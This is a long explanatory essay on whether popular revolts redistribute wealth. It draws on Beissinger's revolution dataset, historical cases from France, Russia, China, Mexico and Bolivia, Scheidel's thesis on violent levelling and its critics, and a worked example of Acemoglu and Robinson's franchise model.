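Other governments kept the loyalty of their security forces and made concessions without losing power. Kenyans stormed parliament in June 2024 over a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Police killed dozens of people, and President William Ruto withdrew the bill but stayed in office. Indonesians protested in August 2025 against large housing allowances for members of parliament, and the protests turned into riots after a police vehicle killed a delivery driver. President Prabowo Subianto, a former general, withdrew some of the perks and reshuffled his cabinet. In India, a movement that began over leaked exam papers forced the education minister to resign in July 2026.

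France's protests began in September 2026 with school pupils angry about teacher shortages and decaying buildings. *From France to Nepal* (Misra, 2026) describes riots and looting in Paris, curfews in several places and bans on some demonstrations. President Emmanuel Macron was still in office in late October and was promising to punish those responsible.

A government can survive a nationwide uprising if its forces are willing to kill on a large scale, as Iran's government did. In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and protests soon spread nationwide. In January, the security forces shot into crowds across the country. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups put the number much higher.

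During Iran's 1979 revolution, the shah depended on a conscript army, and his generals declared it neutral partly because they feared their troops would desert. The new rulers built a separate force, the Revolutionary Guard, to defend their system. It has its own business empire and commands the Basij, a volunteer militia that recruits for loyalty. Men like these have much more to lose from a change of government than conscripts do.

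Little wealth changed hands in any of these countries. Bangladesh's Supreme Court cut the job quotas during the protests, which opened more posts to ordinary applicants but did not redistribute property. Indonesia scrapped a housing allowance worth about $3,000 a month to each of 580 members of parliament, which saved roughly $21 million a year, or about seven cents per Indonesian. Kenya's protesters saved poorer people money by stopping a tax rise, but Dhar reports that the government has since brought the measures back piece by piece in other laws.

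## When a revolt wins, does wealth change hands for good?

The crowds that brought down governments in 2024–26 mostly did not redistribute property. The political scientist Mark Beissinger has found that this is typical of urban civic revolutions. Older revolutions in the countryside redistributed land and income on a huge scale, but they often caused terrible suffering, and in most of the famous cases inequality later returned.

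### The record of 345 revolutions

Beissinger collected 345 revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014. According to Thomson's (2023) review of Beissinger's 2022 book, *The Revolutionary City*, an episode is any case in which demands to replace a regime lead to a mass siege of the government, so the list includes failed revolts.

Beissinger distinguishes social revolutions, which aim to change the class order, from urban civic revolutions, which do not have that aim and try to fill a city's central squares with as many people as possible. According to RevDem's *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, an interview with Beissinger, social revolutions make up less than a quarter of all the episodes. Urban civic revolutions account for about two-fifths of those since 1985. Most of the others had different aims, such as independence from a colonial power.

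Social revolutions typically happened in peasant societies where a few families owned much of the land, whereas urban civic revolutions happen in lower-middle and middle-income countries with little oil, a corrupt and fairly repressive government, and a leader who has held power for a long time. ZNetwork's *What does revolution mean in the 21st century*, another interview, reports that these conditions correctly predict about 80% of urban civic revolutions, though they also predict many that never happened. Poverty, like inequality, is not one of these conditions, as International Policy Digest's *Democratic Versus Social Revolutions* notes. Beissinger's *Location and Rebellion* finds that rural revolutions tend to break out where the state barely reaches the countryside, while urban ones are more closely linked to repression and corruption.

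The type of revolution associated with inequality has almost disappeared. Beissinger told ZNetwork that no social revolution has taken power since the late 1970s or early 1980s. Communist governments eliminated the landlord class in about a third of the world, other governments distributed land to prevent revolution, and millions of young men left their villages for the cities. He thinks someone might still invent an urban form of social revolution, but it would need huge crowds, and its leaders would have to moderate their demands to attract them.

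Unarmed crowds in cities have won far more often than armed rebels there. Beissinger told the podcast Democracy Paradox that about one in five armed urban revolts succeeded before the late twentieth century. Revolutions brought the opposition to power somewhere in the world about once every two years in the early 1900s, and about twice a year by the early 2000s. Still, Beissinger warns that "only extremely large mobilizations truly tip the odds" (Democracy Paradox, *How are Urban Revolutions Different?*, 2022), and he agrees with Chenoweth that success has become rarer in recent years.

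According to RevDem, social revolutions brought much more equality but also more political killing and a steep loss of freedom. After urban civic revolutions, people usually have more political freedom, at least for a while, but corruption stays about as high as before. Beissinger (2024), in *Revolution by the numbers*, adds that "inequality tends to worsen and economic growth lags."

The finding on inequality is less solid than the one on success. *The Revolutionary City* (Beissinger) measures inequality with the Gini coefficient for income and an index of how equally a society distributes its resources, based on experts' ratings of things like access to schools and health care. Neither measure covers who owns the land, houses and companies. Beissinger compares successful revolutions with failed ones and with similar countries that had none. This is a sensible approach, but many urban civic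 revolutions ended communist rule or came in decades when inequality was rising in much of the world, and no matching method can remove all of that influence. Beissinger (2023) says in *The Evolving Study of Revolution* that scholars are only beginning to understand how revolutions affect inequality.

A revolt can also shift from one category to another. Tarrow, in *What's New in Revolutions?*, points out that Tunisia's uprising began with economic demands in poor inland towns and became an urban civic revolution only as it approached the capital. A revolt over hardship can therefore end up changing only the government.

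### Why broad coalitions win and then stall

The size and political breadth that help a city crowd win also make it hard for the winners to redistribute wealth. Suppose 100,000 people fill a square to demand that the president resign. Of these, 40,000 also want lower taxes, 35,000 want higher taxes on the rich, and 25,000 want only honest courts. Demanding a wealth tax may lose the organisers the first group, so they leave it out, the crowd stays large, and the president resigns. The new government then has no mandate for a wealth tax, and more of its supporters oppose one than favour it.

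Beissinger's surveys of participants in Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia suggest that real crowds are about this mixed. Educated and better-off people are overrepresented, and the urban poor are underrepresented. Participants mention corruption and economic problems most often, but someone angry about bribes may still have a flat or a business to protect.

A long war gives a movement time to train its members in an ideology, drive out those who disagree, and build its own army and officials, who can take land from its owners. The Chinese communists fought from the countryside for 21 years before they won in 1949. An urban civic revolution, such as Ukraine's 17-day Orange Revolution of 2004, takes over the old government's police, courts and tax offices, along with many of the people who had profited from them.

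After the Orange Revolution, Ukraine's new government took back a steelworks, Kryvorizhstal, that the old one had sold to two well-connected businessmen for about $800 million. The state gained a lot of money by reselling it for $4.8 billion, but the buyer was still a billionaire, the steel magnate Lakshmi Mittal. Members of the government then disagreed about which other sales to reverse, and in 2010 voters elected Viktor Yanukovych, the man the revolution had kept out of office.

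### France: land for those who could pay

In November 1789 the French National Assembly seized the land of the Catholic Church. The government later took the estates of émigrés, people who had fled the revolution. Together these holdings made up roughly a tenth of France. The state was nearly bankrupt, so it auctioned most of the land instead of giving it away.

Auctions favoured people who already had money. Officials often sold a whole farm as one lot, which suited merchants, lawyers and rich farmers. Some villagers bid together, and in 1793 the government ordered smaller lots for émigré land, but most landless labourers still couldn't afford any.

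The historian Georges Lefebvre traced land ownership in the Nord, a district in northern France where peasants did unusually well. Between 1789 and 1802, the Church's share of the land fell from 20% to zero and the nobles' share from 22% to 12%. The share of propertied townspeople rose from about 16% to 28%, and that of peasants from about 30% to 42%. Both groups gained about 12 percentage points, but there were far fewer propertied townspeople, so they gained much more per person.

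Peasants also stopped paying feudal dues and the tithe, and neither came back. This helped peasants who owned their farms more than those who rented, because landlords could add the value of the old tithe to the rent. Buyers of the seized estates kept them even after the monarchy returned. In 1825 the king's government compensated the émigrés with taxpayer-funded bonds.

The French revolutionaries also began to tax and record inheritances, and Piketty used those records in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) to measure the concentration of wealth. Between the early nineteenth century and about 1910, the richest tenth's share of French wealth rose from 80–85% to almost 90%, and the richest 1%'s share rose from 45–50% to about 60%. Piketty's rough estimates for the years before 1789 are close to those for 1910. The revolution may therefore have lowered inequality for a few decades,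 but any such effect had disappeared within about a century.

Most of France's wealthy people in 1910 owned city buildings, company shares and foreign bonds, and did not owe their fortunes to feudal privilege. The revolution had made private property more secure, and for most of the nineteenth century the tax on inheritances from parent to child was only about 1%. The law made parents divide most of their property among all their children, but wealth still became more concentrated.

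Courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror of 1793–94, and the civil war in the Vendée, in western France, killed perhaps 200,000.

### Russia and China: levelling by force

The Russian Revolution reduced income inequality much more. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) combines tax data, surveys and national accounts to estimate who received Russia's income over more than a century.

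| Share of income received by | 1905 | Late Soviet period | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest 1% | nearly 20% | about 5% | about 20% |
| The richest 10% | about 47% | under 25% | about 45% |
| The poorest 50% | about 17% | about 30% | about 17% |

The poorest half of Russians had almost the same share of income in 2015 as under the tsar in 1905, but their share was much higher for roughly two generations in between. The revolution's effect therefore lasted a long time for the people who lived through it. However, the 1905 estimate is rough, and the Soviet figures leave out privileges that officials received in kind.

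Russian peasants divided up the estates in 1917 and 1918, often before any official arrived, and the new Bolshevik government approved what they had done. They kept the land for little more than a decade. The state had already destroyed the old elite when, from 1929, Stalin's government took the peasants' land by forcing them onto collective farms. In 1930–31 it deported about 1.8 million people as "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people, and the secret police shot nearly 700,000 more in 1937–38, many of them ordinary workers and farmers.

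China followed a similar path. Before and after their victory in 1949, the communists sent teams into villages to classify each family as landlords, rich peasants, middle peasants or poor peasants. The teams organised public meetings where villagers accused and often beat the landlords. By the early 1950s about 43% of China's farmland had passed to around 60% of its rural people. Estimates of deaths in the process commonly run from one to two million. By the end of 1956 nearly all the new owners had lost their plots to collective farms, and the famine of 1959–61 followed.

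China returned to family farming after 1978 and gradually allowed private business. According to *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China* (Piketty, Yang and Zucman, 2019), the richest tenth's share of income rose from 27% in 1978 to 41% in 2015, while the poorest half's share fell from 27% to 15%. Farmland did not return to private landlords, because villages still own it collectively and families hold only the right to use it. The new fortunes came mainly from housing and companies, so the revolution's ban on private ownership of farmland did little to prevent them.

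### Mexico and Bolivia: land that stayed redistributed

Mexico provides the best evidence that revolt can cause redistribution. Its revolution of 1910–20 killed about a million people, partly through hunger and disease. The constitution of 1917 allowed the government to break up large estates, and over the following decades it gave more than half of Mexico's surface area to groups of villagers as ejidos, farms made up of individual plots and common land.

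In *Path Dependence in Development* (2012), Melissa Dell asked whether the municipalities that rebelled received more land. Those municipalities might have received land anyway, so she used drought as an instrument for rebellion. Municipalities that had suffered severe drought just before the revolution were much more likely to rebel. Dell estimated that rebellion raised the share of a municipality's land that became ejidos by 22 percentage points. As in other rainfall studies, the estimate may be distorted if drought also affected land redistribution in ways other than through rebellion.

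Land reform calmed these rebellious municipalities, but today they are poorer than others, with more farming and less industry, and their voters have replaced the party in power less often. Dell blames the terms of the land grants. Villagers could not sell, rent out or mortgage their plots, so a family that wanted to move to a city had to give up its farm for nothing. Politicians also had to approve many decisions about the land, which made villagers dependent on the ruling party.

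In 1992 Mexico ended the programme and let villagers rent out their plots and, under certain conditions, sell them. Most ejido land has stayed with the villages, but farmland now makes up a small part of the country's wealth. Two years earlier, the government had sold the national telephone company to a group led by Carlos Slim, who later became one of the richest people in the world. The richest tenth of Mexicans again receive more than half of all income.

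In Bolivia, armed miners and townspeople, joined by much of the police, defeated the army in three days in April 1952. About 600 people died, far fewer than in Mexico or Russia. The new government nationalised the largest tin mines. Before the revolution, the 6% of landowners with the largest estates had held 92% of the country's farmland. Peasants began occupying estates, and a 1953 decree gave many of them the plots they had been farming and ended the unpaid labour landlords had demanded.

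Bolivia's land reform was weakest in the eastern lowlands. Later governments, especially the military regime of the 1970s, gave huge tracts there to ranchers and commercial farmers, creating new large estates. In the highlands, peasants' plots shrank as each generation divided them among its children.

In *Revolution and the Rebirth of Inequality* (1981), the sociologist Jonathan Kelley and the historian Herbert Klein use Bolivia to explain why inequality can return even if nobody seizes the land back. They argue that landlords had kept the peasants poor but roughly equal. Suppose one peasant family grows 10 sacks of potatoes a year and another, with better skills, grows 20. If the landlord leaves each family only 5 sacks, they are equally poor. Once he is gone, they keep 10 and 20. Both are better off, but one has twice as much as the other and can pay for schooling, tools or a truck, so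 the children of the two families start life further apart than their parents did.

In this example, the gap between landlords and peasants closes, but some peasants grow richer than others. Kelley and Klein predicted that total inequality would fall at first and then rise, perhaps eventually beyond its old level. Surveys of rural Bolivians from the mid-1960s fitted the early part of this pattern, with some peasants already pulling ahead through education. The later rise was a forecast, and it is hard to test because the land grants in the east would have raised inequality anyway.

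The legal privileges that revolutions abolished have mostly stayed abolished, even where wealth became concentrated again. French nobles never regained their feudal dues, nor Bolivia's landlords the right to unpaid labour. Mexico's villages also kept most of their land.

### How inequality returns

In Russia, officials became a new elite before anyone privatised the economy. Milovan Djilas, who had helped lead Yugoslavia's communist revolution, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that party officials controlled state property much as owners would. Senior Soviet officials had special shops, hospitals and country houses. But they could lose these privileges with their jobs, and they could not legally sell a state factory or leave it to their children. Many therefore had good reason to support private ownership when the chance came.

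Privatisation began in 1992, when the government gave every Russian a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising so fast that many people sold their vouchers for very little, often to managers or dealers who knew what the companies were worth. In 1995 a few bankers lent money to the government and took shares in oil and metal companies as security. The government did not repay them, and the bankers acquired some of Russia's most valuable companies cheaply in auctions they had helped to arrange. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the poorest half's share of income fell from about 30% to less than 10% in five years before it partly recovered. Housing privatisation spread some wealth more widely, because families could take ownership of their flats for almost nothing.

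Concentrating wealth in the state, even in the name of the poor, therefore carries a risk, because whoever later controls its sale can transfer all of it to a few people within a few years. Breaking up thousands of scattered family farms is much slower.

The families of old elites can also recover after losing everything they own. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina and colleagues, 2020) compared Chinese people whose grandparents had been landlords or rich peasants with people from other families. In the former elite families, the parents had no head start, because the state had taken the family's land and, in the 1960s and 1970s, often kept children with a "bad" class label out of universities and good jobs. The grandchildren have still completed about 11% more schooling than people from other families and earn about 16% more.

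Alesina and colleagues think families passed on skills and attitudes, which land reform teams could not confiscate. The grandchildren of the old elite were more likely to say that hard work leads to success, and worked longer hours. Their family networks had also survived. These explanations are plausible, but survey data aren't enough to fully separate them.

The old elite's grandchildren earn 16 percent more than people from other families, which is a small gap compared with the one between a landlord and his tenants. The same families can do better than others even after two generations without their property, but this advantage can explain only a little of China's present inequality, which depends much more on what happened to wages, housing and private business after 1978.

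### Did the poor take the land?

Much of the world's land reform did not follow a victorious revolt. In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, the political scientist Michael Albertus (2015) compiled records of land reform going back to 1900 and found that dictatorships redistributed land more often than democracies did. This is surprising if redistribution depends on the majority's power, since the poor have more influence in a democracy.

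Albertus attributes this to conflict within the elite. Rulers who depend on landowners for money or political support leave their estates alone, but rulers with other backers, such as the army or a party, may see landowners as dangerous rivals. They can ruin these rivals and win the gratitude of peasants by seizing the estates. A dictator can do this quickly, whereas landowners in a democracy can often delay or block a reform through the courts and the legislature.

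One of his main examples is Peru, where General Juan Velasco took power in a coup in 1968. Few of Velasco's fellow officers came from landowning families, and in 1969 the new government began seizing the great estates, starting with the rich sugar plantations on the coast. By the late 1970s the old landed class had lost most of its property. The permanent workers on the best estates gained the most, while seasonal labourers got little. Egypt's land reform of 1952 also came from army officers who had just seized power, and who wanted to break the power of the large landowners who had dominated politics under the king.

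In these cases rulers gave the poor land that they had not seized themselves, so counting every land reform as a victory for popular revolt would greatly overstate what revolts have achieved. Peasants who owe their land to a ruler also have little power to stop his successors from changing the terms on which they hold it.

Beissinger gives more weight to popular pressure and thinks fear of social revolution led many governments to hand out land. Both explanations can be true of the same reform, since fear may make a government want reform while a split with the landowners makes it able to carry it out. Velasco's officers, for example, had reason to worry about another uprising, because Peruvian peasants had occupied estates in the early 1960s and the army had fought guerrillas in 1965.

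El Salvador's military rulers and coffee planters feared revolt for decades before their alliance broke. In January 1932 thousands of peasants in the coffee districts rebelled, and the army killed at least 10,000 people in the following weeks. The officers who ruled the country after that kept their alliance with the planters, and there was no major land reform for almost half a century. In October 1979 a group of younger officers overthrew the government and broke with the planters. Five months later the new government seized the largest estates, as the country slid into civil war.

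## How much levelling of wealth came from causes other than revolt?

Several of the largest recorded falls in inequality did not begin with an uprising. The historian Walter Scheidel surveyed them in *The Great Leveler* (2017), a history of inequality since the Stone Age. He argues that only upheaval has ended extreme inequality, but he doubts that the inequality itself causes the upheaval.

### Four causes, only one of them revolt

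*Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (Scheidel, 2017), a book extract, attributes every major fall in inequality that Scheidel could find to one or more of four causes: wars that mobilise a whole society, revolutions that remake the class order, the collapse of states, and lethal plagues. In the long periods between these shocks, inequality was usually high or rising.

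Only one of Scheidel's four levelling forces is revolt, and most revolts don't level wealth. Scheidel writes that peasant and urban risings were common before modern times but usually failed. Modern civil wars tend to increase inequality. His lecture slides, *Unmaking inequality* (2017), cite a study of 128 countries from 1960 to 2005 in which inequality rose during civil wars and rose especially fast just after them. A few people profiteered, the poor lost access to markets, and governments taxed and spent less. Scheidel thinks the two world wars set off the biggest communist revolutions, so even these were partly a product of war.

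The collapse of a state levels wealth without giving the poor anything. Everyone may suffer, but the rich have more to lose because their wealth depends on offices, connections and protection that the state provides. In another extract, which accompanies an interview in The Economist's *Can inequality only be fixed by war, revolution or plague?* (2018), Scheidel describes the last Roman aristocrats queuing for handouts from the pope.

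### The Black Death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the population within about five years. It left fields, mills and barns intact, so each survivor had more land to work.

Suppose each labourer's work brings a landlord 10 coins, and 120 labourers compete for 100 jobs. Landlords can pay 3 coins, just enough to live on, because they can easily replace anyone who refuses. If a plague leaves 80 labourers for the same 100 jobs, landlords have to outbid one another for workers, and the wage can rise towards 10.

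According to *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (Eaton, 2017), wages doubled or tripled for many western European workers while landlords' fortunes shrank. These gains took decades, and in England high food prices cancelled much of the early rise. Wealth also became more equal. The historian Guido Alfani estimates from tax records that the richest tenth's share of wealth in Piedmont, in northern Italy, fell from about 61% in 1300 to 47% in 1450.

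English landowners tried to stop the rise in wages by law. An ordinance of 1349 and a statute of 1351 capped wages at their level before the plague and required able-bodied people without land to accept work at those rates. Courts fined thousands of labourers. But lords needed workers for the harvest, and many paid above the limit or added meals and cash on the side. The laws probably slowed the rise, but they couldn't prevent it.

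In 1381 a poll tax averaging a shilling a head, several days' pay for a labourer, set off a revolt across much of south-eastern England. Rebels entered London in June, killed the archbishop of Canterbury and the royal treasurer, and demanded an end to serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord and obliged them to work for him. Richard II, who was 14, agreed. After his men killed the rebel leader Wat Tyler and the crowds went home, he took back his promises, and his government executed many rebels.

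The rebels were generally better off than their grandparents had been. They revolted when wages were rising and the authorities were trying to hold wages down, which fits Tocqueville's account of revolt much better than the theory that desperation causes it. Their defeat did not stop the levelling. Over the following century serfdom withered in England, largely because lords who insisted on the old duties lost tenants to lords who didn't. The revolt may have helped a little by making governments wary of another such tax, but the shortage of workers had begun to raise wages a generation earlier and continued to do so after the defeat.

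### Why scarcity did not free the east

Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, a review of Scheidel's book, notes that plague reduced inequality much more, and for longer, in north-western Europe, where restrictions on labourers fell away, than in eastern Europe, where they stayed or grew tighter.

Landlords have a stronger motive to coerce labourers when labour is scarce, as the economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970. In the example above, a landlord who can legally stop his labourers from leaving still pays them 3 coins and keeps 7, however many empty fields his neighbours have. English lords also wanted to keep their labourers from leaving, but eastern lords were better able to do it. The east had fewer and weaker towns where a runaway could hide. Nobles ran the local courts, and kings who depended on their support let them write the rules. Poland's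 noble-dominated parliament sharply limited peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496. In Hungary, nobles crushed a peasant revolt in 1514 and punished the peasants by abolishing their freedom to move.

The two halves of Europe also differed in ways other than the plague. Most of these laws came more than a century after it, when grain exports to the west were making forced labour more profitable, and parts of the east may have lost fewer people to the plague. Still, the comparison suggests that scarcity helps workers only if they can accept a better offer.

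The western gains also faded. Stanford University's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* reports Scheidel's view that population growth later eroded them. The plague of 1629–31 killed roughly a third of the people in northern Italy but had little effect on the distribution of wealth there. Alfani thinks this is partly because rich families had learned to set up their estates so that heirs could not divide or sell them.

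### How the world wars levelled

The world wars reduced wealth at the top in several ways. Bombing destroyed factories and houses. Inflation wiped out the value of government bonds, which wealthy families held in large amounts, though it ruined many middle-class savers too. Governments controlled rents, prices and dividends, and they taxed high incomes at rates far above those of 1913. Britain's top rate reached 97.5% during the Second World War.

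*Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2026) found that the richest 1% in Germany owned close to 50% of private wealth in 1895 and own 26% today. Nearly all of the fall took place between 1914 and 1952.

*Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (2022), a working paper by Albers and colleagues, estimates what caused the fall in the top share of wealth. The share fell by more than 11 percentage points between 1914 and 1934, mainly because the market value of businesses collapsed in the First World War, the hyperinflation of 1923 and the Great Depression, though the factories were largely intact. It fell by another 10 points during and after the Second World War. Physical destruction and the dismantling of plants account for about 3 of those points, and a tax called the *Lastenausgleich*, or "equalisation of burdens", accounts for about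 3 more. The tax took roughly half of the net wealth that households still had in 1948, above a small allowance. Owners could pay it over thirty years, and much of the money went to refugees and people who had lost their homes. Of the causes the paper measures, this tax is the clearest case of redistribution.

In England and Wales, the richest 1% owned 69% of wealth just before the First World War, according to Scheidel's slides. In a separate series by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Alan Harrison, their share was about 47% in 1950 and about 30% in 1970. The two series use different methods, but the timing clearly differed from Germany's, because much of the British fall came in peacetime.

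### Was it the violence?

Scheidel's critics accept most of his history but dispute what caused the levelling. The sociologist Payne (2019) points out that many violent shocks did not reduce inequality, so violence alone can't explain the ones that did. He suggests that all four of Scheidel's causes gave ordinary people more power. Plague made workers scarce, and industrial war made governments depend on ordinary people as soldiers and munitions workers. The contrast between England and Poland supports this explanation, but the German figures fit it less well, since a collapse in share prices made the rich poorer without giving workers more power.

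Hoyer puts more weight on institutions. After 1945 the American occupation gave Japan new labour protections and a more progressive tax system, and Hoyer asks whether the war or these reforms made the country more equal. He also criticises Scheidel for mostly collecting cases that fit his thesis. Portugal became much more equal during the Second World War without fighting in it, and Scheidel says only that the reasons remain to be explained.

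Sweden is a harder case for Scheidel, because its wealth data cover a long period and, as Roine (2009) notes, it fought in neither world war. The richest 1% of Swedes owned around half of the country's wealth in 1920 and about a fifth by the mid-1970s. Scheidel's answer is that the wars and the fear of communism also changed policy in countries that did not fight. That is plausible for Sweden, which mobilised its army in case of invasion and copied some of its neighbours' policies. But it also makes his thesis very hard to test, because if the wars were still affecting every rich country after 1945, no peaceful levelling in any of them can count as evidence against it.

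In *Wealth and History*, the economist Daniel Waldenström (2024) argues that most lasting equalisation came from ordinary people acquiring wealth of their own, so it did not require wars or heavy taxes on capital. Around 1900, most private wealth consisted of farms, estates and businesses, which the rich owned. According to a review of his book by the Independent Institute, housing and funded pensions made up about 25% of wealth in 1890 and around 70% by 2010.

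The society of 100 people shows how this could work. Suppose the ten rich people keep their 73 coins each, while the other ninety buy homes and save for retirement until they have 10 coins each instead of 3. The top tenth's share of wealth falls from 73% to 45% and the Gini falls from 0.63 to 0.35, even though nobody has lost any coins.

But in the example, the ten rich people still had 73 coins at the end, even though total wealth had grown by 63%. If their fortunes had grown as fast as everyone else's, inequality would not have fallen, so Waldenström still has to explain why the rich fell behind. High taxes, rent controls and wartime losses are possible reasons. Homes and pensions are also a poor explanation for Germany, where the top share dropped before most families had much of either. They fit Britain and Sweden after 1950 far better.

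Scholars also disagree about why home ownership spread. Waldenström mentions democracy, education and better labour rights, which raised workers' earnings and let them save. Scheidel told Eaton that democracy, trade unions and universal schooling "interacted with these violent shocks" in the twentieth century. Both accounts can be partly right, because a union that grew strong during a war may still have been winning pay rises twenty years later.

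### Levelling in peacetime

In the 2000s income inequality fell across most of Latin America, one of the most unequal regions in the world, without a war or a social revolution. The average Gini for income dropped from about 0.53 in the late 1990s to about 0.50 in 2010. Wider schooling had reduced the wage advantage of educated workers, several governments raised minimum wages, and cash payments such as Brazil's Bolsa Família reached millions of poor families. High prices for the region's exports helped to pay for all this. Mass protests brought down presidents in Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador during the decade, but inequality also fell in Brazil, where nothing similar happened.

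Green (2017), in *The Great Leveller*, raised this case with Scheidel and argued that Scheidel's sweeping history was "not the last word". Scheidel had already called the region the most promising candidate for peaceful levelling, but he thought the fall was modest and might not last. His caution is reasonable, because a drop of three points on a 100-point scale is small beside the fall in Europe between 1914 and 1950, and progress slowed in the mid-2010s. The surveys behind these figures also miss many of the richest people, and Brazilian tax records suggest that the top 1% lost little or nothing. The gains to poor families were still real, and they involved far fewer deaths than any of Scheidel's four causes.

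The classicist Victor Davis Hanson writes in Inference that many Greek city-states between 500 and 300 BCE kept landholdings fairly equal by limiting the size of farms and making the rich pay for public ceremonies. Scheidel instead attributes the relative equality of Athens to direct democracy and mass military service. This equality existed only among citizens, and many of these cities depended on slaves who owned nothing.

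Scheidel told The Economist that keeping a society equal is easier than making it equal, and he does not claim that peaceful reform is impossible. The record supports a limited version of his thesis. Before the twentieth century, large falls in inequality almost always came with mass death or the collapse of a state. Since then, reforms have reduced inequality without violence, though usually by less. Nobody can say how far Europe's post-war reforms would have gone without the wars.

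### Does inequality bring the violence about?

Even if large-scale levelling always needed a catastrophe, an unequal society might never have one. The popular claim depends on inequality causing its own correction, but First Things' *War and Inequality* quotes The Economist's summary of Scheidel's view, that inequality does not carry within it "the seeds of its own demise." Scheidel is wary of theories like Goldstone's and Turchin's, in which pressures inside a society build up until it breaks down, because he thinks they neglect outside shocks.

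The Black Death is the clearest example of levelling that inequality did not cause. The bacterium spread along trade routes and struck equal and unequal places alike. The world wars are more debatable. The economist Branko Milanovic argues that inequality helped to cause the First World War, because rich Europeans had more savings than they could profitably invest at home and pushed their governments to compete for colonies. Historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with alliances, nationalism and the decisions of a few leaders in July 1914. If Milanovic is right, inequality did lead to its own reversal, but through a war between governments in which millions of poor men died, rather than a revolt of the poor against the rich.

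Without such a shock, inequality can keep rising for a very long time. The richest 1% of people in England and Wales owned 39% of the wealth in 1700, 55% in 1810, 61% in 1875 and 69% just before the First World War. This rise continued through the Luddite and Captain Swing unrest.

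## Do elites give up wealth to prevent revolt?

A failed revolt may still lead to some redistribution later if it frightens the elite into making concessions. The Luddites and the Swing rioters lost, but Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, a little over a year after the Swing riots, and again in 1867 and 1884. By 1914 Britain was taxing the rich to help pay for old-age pensions.

### Why money may not be enough

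*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, argues that elites who fear revolt give the poor the vote because the poor can't trust a promise of future payments. Richard II and the Sussex farmers who raised wages during the Swing riots both broke their promises once the danger had passed. People who expect this won't give up a chance to revolt in return for a promise. The vote lets the poor keep taxing the rich even when there is no threat of revolt, so it costs elites more than simply paying the poor not to revolt.

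Acemoglu and Robinson turned this argument into a model with two groups, a poor majority and a rich elite that starts with all the political power. Each year in the model has four steps.

1. Everyone learns whether conditions favour a revolt. They do in a fraction q of years, such as those of a slump or a lost war.
2. The elite chooses whether to give the poor the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate itself, and the state shares the revenue equally among everyone.
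3. The poor choose whether to revolt. If they do, they take over the economy for good and the rich lose everything, but only a share m of the economy survives the upheaval (the paper uses the Greek letter mu). In unfavourable years m is zero, so nobody revolts.
4. If the poor have the vote and haven't revolted, they set the tax rate that year and every year after.

### A worked example

In the earlier society of 100 people, the coins now represent yearly income. Ninety people earn 3 coins each, ten earn 73 each, and the average is 10.

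In the model, even poor voters tax no more than 20%, because people can move their property into informal work that the state can't tax. Property there earns 0.8 coins for every coin it would earn in the open, so a higher tax would drive everyone into informal work. At 20%, the state collects 200 coins and pays 2 to each person. A poor person keeps 2.4 coins after tax and receives 2, for a total of 4.4. A rich person ends up with 60.4 instead of 73.

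After a revolt, the ninety share whatever survives of the 1,000 coins, or about 11.1 × m each. This is more than their present 3 coins if m is above 0.27, which is also the poor's present share of all income. In general, the poor gain from revolt when a larger fraction of the economy would survive than they already have, so greater inequality makes revolt worthwhile at a higher level of destruction.

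Suppose m is 0.35, so a revolt would give each poor person 3.89 coins a year. The vote gives them 4.4, so it prevents a revolt. It is harder to judge whether temporary payments would also prevent one, because they raise a poor person's income to 4.4 coins only in years when the elite feels threatened. In other years it falls back to 3.

The poor in this example value each year 90% as much as the year before it. The present year then has a tenth of the total weight and all later years together have nine-tenths. Temporary payments add 1.4 coins this year for certain, and 1.4 coins in a fraction q of later years, so they are worth as much as a steady income of:

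3 + 1.4 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

This equals 3.89 when q is about 0.59. If threats come in 20% of years, the payments are worth 3.39 coins, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote. If threats come in 80% of years, maximum payments would be worth 4.15 coins, so the elite can keep power by taxing at only about 15.5% in the threatening years.

| Share of the economy that would survive a revolt (m) | What the elite does |
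|---|---|
| Below 0.27 | Concedes nothing |
| 0.27 to 0.28 | Makes temporary payments, which are enough however rare the threats are |
| 0.28 to 0.40 | Gives the vote if threats are rare, and makes temporary payments if they are frequent |
| Above 0.40 | Can't prevent a revolt, even by giving the vote |

The model implies, surprisingly, that an elite under constant threat is less likely to share power. Frequent threats make its promises to redistribute wealth believable, because it will soon be forced to redistribute again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance in the 1880s, while Britain and France, where organised labour was weaker, extended the vote.

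More inequality also makes temporary payments less effective. If the ninety had 2.5 coins each instead of 3, with m still at 0.35, payments would prevent revolt only if threats came in at least 92% of years. If they had 2 coins each, even the vote would not prevent revolt, because the 20% tax would raise their income to only 3.6 coins.

The model therefore supports the popular claim only under certain conditions. An elite that faces no serious threat gives up nothing, however unequal the society is. When the elite does give way, it loses some income but keeps its property. In the example, the vote moves 126 coins a year from rich to poor and lowers the income Gini from 0.63 to about 0.50.

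### What the model assumes

In the model, every attempted revolt succeeds. In Chenoweth's count of real campaigns, about half of the nonviolent ones and a quarter of the violent ones succeeded. Suppose half of revolts fail and failed rebels end up with 2 coins a year instead of 3. People would then gain by revolting only if m were above 0.36, so at 0.35 the elite would concede nothing.

It also assumes that nobody free-rides, because the winners can exclude anyone who didn't take part from the gains, so the poor can act as a single player. This assumption removes the problem that Olson and Tullock thought most important, and probably makes revolt look much more likely than it is.

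The vote is also permanent in the model, though it wasn't in France. All French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

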